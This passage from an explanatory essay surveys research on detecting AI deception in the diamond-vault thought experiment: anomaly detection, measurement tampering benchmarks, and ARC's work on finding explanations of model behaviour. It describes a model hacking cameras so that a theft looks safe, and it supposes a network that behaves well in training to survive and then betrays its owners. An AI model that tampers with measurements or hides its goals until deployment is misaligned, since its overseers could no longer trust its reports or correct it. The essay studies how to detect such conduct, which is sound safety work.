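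Mechanistic anomaly detection does not need the second assumption, because it does not depend on whether a state is the predictor's own belief. It does not need the fourth either, because the explanation can be a mathematical object that no person could read. It needs only a weak form of the first, that a hidden theft changes how the predictor produces its forecast. It has an advantage over a reporter when the predictor has memorized one kind of break-in and models everything else, because a detector could flag a forecast that comes from memory even if no state represents the theft. If the predictor also forecasts ordinary nights from a table, the detector has no difference to find between those forecasts and the memorized one.

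### How to count reasons

A real network may forecast a diamond for many reasons, and tampering may be among them even if the training examples contain none, because the predictor may give tampering some probability anyway. Christiano's proposal for this case can be worked through with invented numbers. Suppose the safe-looking forecasts in training divide up as follows:

| Reason for the forecast | Share of forecasts |
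|---|---|
| Nobody comes | 80% |
| An alarm scares the thief off | 15% |
| The bolt holds | 4.5% |
| A fog machine drives the thief out | 0.4% |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.1% |

The developers don't know which reasons are good, but they prepared the training set carefully and are confident that bad reasons account for less than 1 percent of it. They therefore treat any set of reasons that covers at least 99 percent of the training set as possibly the complete set of good ones. For each new forecast, they find which of these sets explains the forecast least well and reject the plan if that set fails to explain it.

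Every such set must include the bolt, so the detector passes a plan that relies on it. A set can leave out tampering, so the detector flags a plan that relies on tampering. It also flags a plan that relies on the harmless fog machine. Lowering the limit from 1 percent to 0.2 percent would let the fog machine plan pass, provided the developers could be that confident about their training set.

If nobody tried to steal the diamond in training, defences against theft will be entirely new to the detector, and it may flag a clever one as readily as a hacked camera. Christiano calls this a more severe problem than occasional false alarms, because the owner wanted a powerful system partly for its clever defences.

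His suggested remedy uses a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. After an undisturbed night or a successful defence, the camera and the plate both give good readings because the diamond is safe. A robber who hacks the camera and weighs down the plate can produce the same readings without the diamond being safe. The developers can therefore look for where the causes of the two readings meet.

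Suppose the diamond is safe in 90 percent of the training cases, and both sensors look good exactly when it is. They then look good together 90 percent of the time, whereas independent sensors would do so 81 percent of the time. Any acceptable explanation has to account for that excess, so it must include the link from the diamond's safety to both sensors. The developers also require it to explain each sensor's reading in the new case. If the plan is a clever defence, the explanation must then include the link from the defence to the diamond's safety, which also explains why the sensors agree. If the plan hacks the sensors, an explanation can account for each reading separately without explaining why they agree, so the detector flags the plan.

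### Whether "another reason" brings content back in

The developers have to say when two forecasts have the same reason, though they never have to say what any internal state means. At the finest level of detail, the network handles every input slightly differently, so every forecast has its own reason. At the coarsest level, every forecast of a diamond has the same reason, which is that the network has computed that the camera will show one. The owner needs a level at which a theft changes the reason for the forecast but a new kind of bolt does not.

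The two sensors don't guarantee that level. Suppose the robber leaves a glass copy weighted to match the diamond. Both readings look good because a heavy object that looks like a diamond is on the plate, and the real diamond affects the sensors through this same common cause. An explanation that covers both readings in the new case would include the link from the copy to the common cause, so it would account for their agreement. The detector would miss the theft, although the stricter version without the second sensor would have caught it. This is the disjunction problem again, with "diamond" and "diamond-like object of the right weight" as the rival contents.

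Christiano expects the real world to offer a much richer set of relationships than two sensors do. A jeweller or a hammer would distinguish the copy from the diamond, as they did when the question was what the predictor is disposed to forecast. Content therefore still matters in choosing the trusted examples and sensors, which have to pick out the diamond and not something that merely resembles it. The detector has an easier task than a reporter, since it has to get only one distinction right instead of a whole dictionary. But it still needs a version of the third assumption, that there is a fact about whether two forecasts arise in the same way that doesn't depend on who is comparing them. It also needs a version of the fifth, that all equally good ways of sorting the reasons agree about a theft.

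Christiano also hopes to catch systems that behave well only in training. Suppose a network that secretly wants to make paperclips predicts videos accurately during training in order to survive, and later gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. Its predictions depend on its beliefs about the video during training and on its strategy later, so a detector might pick up the change. But one could equally say that the network always acted for the same reason, to get more paperclips, so here too, whether the betrayal is anomalous depends on the level of description.

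Researchers also bring back belief when they want to test a detector. Christiano lists five pairs of mechanisms in language models that a good method should distinguish, and describes four of them by what the model "thinks". In one, a character in a story gives a wrong answer either because the model doesn't know the right one or because it thinks the character doesn't. An experimenter has to establish which explanation is correct before scoring the detector.

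### Sensors that agree because of tampering

In 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues turned a narrower version of the vault problem into a benchmark for measurement tampering detection. Developers have several measurements of one outcome, a model that predicts the measurements accurately, and some examples trusted to be free of tampering. A method has to pick out the real successes among the remaining examples where every measurement indicates success.

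Roger and colleagues built four sets of text examples, including a small version of the diamond vault. Their methods did better than simple baselines on most of the sets but fell short of the best possible performance. The language models of that time were much weaker than today's, so the scores are little guide to current systems. The framing is less dated. It drops the second assumption, since a method succeeds if it is right about the outcome, whatever the model believes. It also needs no full translation, because people ask only one yes-or-no question. It still relies on the first assumption, because something in the model must respond differently to real and faked success.

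A later idea at ARC is to test a plan by removing some of its actions, because partial tampering usually makes the cameras disagree. Suppose a plan steals the diamond and feeds a false picture to each of ten cameras, with a separate action for each camera. The developers delete a subset of these ten actions and ask the predictor what the cameras would then show. For all but two of the 1,024 possible subsets, some cameras would show a diamond and others an empty pedestal. If the developers instead delete half the actions from a plan that really protects the diamond, a thief may take it, but all the cameras will show an empty pedestal.

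This test uses none of the five assumptions, because it only compares forecasts, but it can fail in other ways. A plan might hire one person to tamper with every camera. Deleting that action would remove all the tampering at once, so the cameras would still agree. An honest plan might also protect the cameras from a thief who tries to hack them. Deleting half of that protection would make the cameras disagree, and the developers would reject a good plan. Developers could instead delete parts of the explanation for a plan's success, but nobody has worked out how to do that.

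*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested many kinds of detector trained on the internal features of the models that answer correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob. The detectors had to flag examples that differed from the training examples. Some separated the two kinds of example very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The paper suggests that such methods may already be usable where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses need further advances.

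### ARC's search for explanations

Comparing explanations requires a way to find them. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022), Christiano divided the plan into three parts: defining explanations precisely, finding explanations of important behaviours, and checking whether a particular instance of a behaviour happened for the reason a given explanation describes. He had no simple argument that finding explanations was possible, and considered it the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

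David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, came to think that the risk was very high. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he starts with a language model that outputs "Obama" after "Barack". The full explanation involves an election and the history that led up to it, none of which is in the network. ARC would have to accept the pairing as a brute fact about the training data, or what Matolcsi calls an empirical regularity. But if ARC also accepted as a brute fact that the model behaves well whenever somebody asks it to, its explanation of the model's behavior would be useless for safety.

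He then imagines a model that knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but knows no theory that connects them. An explanation of its behaviour would look better if it derived both facts from gravity. A search that rewarded this might use its entire budget rediscovering Newton's physics and never reach the part of the network that hides a deception. So the search should explain only what the model itself understands. ARC's usual answer was that an explanation should "know as much as the model knows", which requires the definition of knowledge that the programme had set out to avoid. Matolcsi never understood how to make this answer precise, and he worried that it might rest on treating the network too much like a person.

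Explanations that appeal to goals raise a similar difficulty. Food appears on a shop's shelves because competent people have the job of putting it there, and any short explanation has to mention their goals. But "The system that guards the vault is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the footage equally well whether the system guards the diamond or hacks the cameras.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) recommends Matolcsi's posts to readers who want to understand the objections. In 2026, someone who had returned to ARC replied under one of them that the plan had changed. ARC now hopes to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation, leaving only facts about the data unexplained. For example, analysing a chess-playing network should give a more accurate estimate of how much losing its queen lowers its chance of winning than playing a set of games would.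 ARC would build one explanation during training, about as long as the network's list of parameters, instead of choosing which behaviours to explain.

According to the reply, a search that prefers simple facts would also avoid treating a model's good behavior as a brute fact. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple regularity, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model. To capture what the model has learned about the world, the reply proposes learning whatever one needs to know about the environment to predict the model's loss. This is a usable substitute for "what the model knows", and it resembles the last of ARC's seven marks of knowing. Like them, it misses knowledge that the model never uses.

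Most of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) current work is on questions that come before these. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer describes the matching sampling principle, which holds that for any type of network and any degree of precision, some method can analyse the weights of random networks of that type and estimate their average behaviour at least as well as running them on sample inputs would. The method must never assume that behaviour it hasn't examined resembles behaviour it has.

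Winer illustrates this with the task of estimating the average score of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40. A sampler divides 40 by 1,000 and estimates 0.04. A mechanistic estimator presumes that the scores are balanced and unrelated to one another, so it treats the 1,000 scores as no evidence about the rest. It divides 40 by 2³⁰ and estimates about 0.00000004. If the scores had a hidden pattern, ARC would expect there to be a short argument that shows it, which one could give to the estimator as advice.

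ARC hopes to estimate in this way how often a network would do something catastrophic, without waiting for an example, and then to train the network until the estimate is low. This avoids all five assumptions because it involves no translation. But Winer writes that the plan still lacks a mathematical function that scores the network's outputs or the states of the world they lead to. For the SmartVault, the output is a video, and a video that shows a safe diamond scores well whether or not the diamond is safe. The programme would need anomaly detection to tell the vault's owner which is the case, and Winer lists anomaly detection as optional. He writes that nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture, that he can't begin to say how it would work, and that ARC has mostly set it aside.

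Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he bets the programme on two claims. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding these explanations for neural networks isn't much harder than training the networks, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. He still thinks explanations would help developers train systems on the causes of good-looking observations, but says ARC has spent little time on this recently because finding explanations at all is probably the bottleneck.

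### A reporter trained for the truth

Developers could instead train the reporter to say where the diamond is, regardless of what the predictor believes. The problem then no longer needs the second, third and fifth assumptions. If one translation of an internal state implies that the diamond is safe and another implies that it is gone, the diamond's location determines which answer is right. The predictor's states are evidence that the reporter may use, correct or ignore.

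Most owners want the reporter to tell them what is true, even if the predictor believes otherwise, and ARC's own goal is already close to this. If the predictor confuses the thief's two bags, for example, a truthful reporter corrects the mistake instead of passing it on.

The main objection is that a truthful reporter would have to find out what is happening in the vault, and doing that for plans beyond human understanding amounts to automating science. Someone would also have to check the reporter, and someone else would have to check the checker. When the reporter disagreed with the predictor, its answer wouldn't reveal what the predictor was thinking. That matters little for a system that only forecasts video, but it matters a lot for one that chooses its own actions and might be trying to deceive its owner.

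The fourth assumption also remains. Suppose the vault holds a piece of jadeite before anyone has distinguished jadeite from nephrite, and some process turns it into nephrite. "The jade is still there" is true, but the owner may have valued something that only jadeite has. A reporter that adopted the more precise vocabulary without saying so might give answers that were true in its own terms but would mislead the owner.

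The reply that people want the truth is right about the goal, but it doesn't supply a training method. A truthful reporter would be trained on the same labels as a translator, which are people's judgments about cases they can check. It can learn from these to correct the predictor about the bags, because people can open the bags. It can't learn to correct the predictor about an attack that corrupts the camera's memory in a way no human understands, because nobody can label one. In that case it has to either translate the predictor's states or work out what happened from the footage, which requires knowing the science. Asking for the truth makes the question well posed for every predictor, including those whose beliefs are indeterminate, but the owner still has no way to train for the answer in the cases that prompted the problem.
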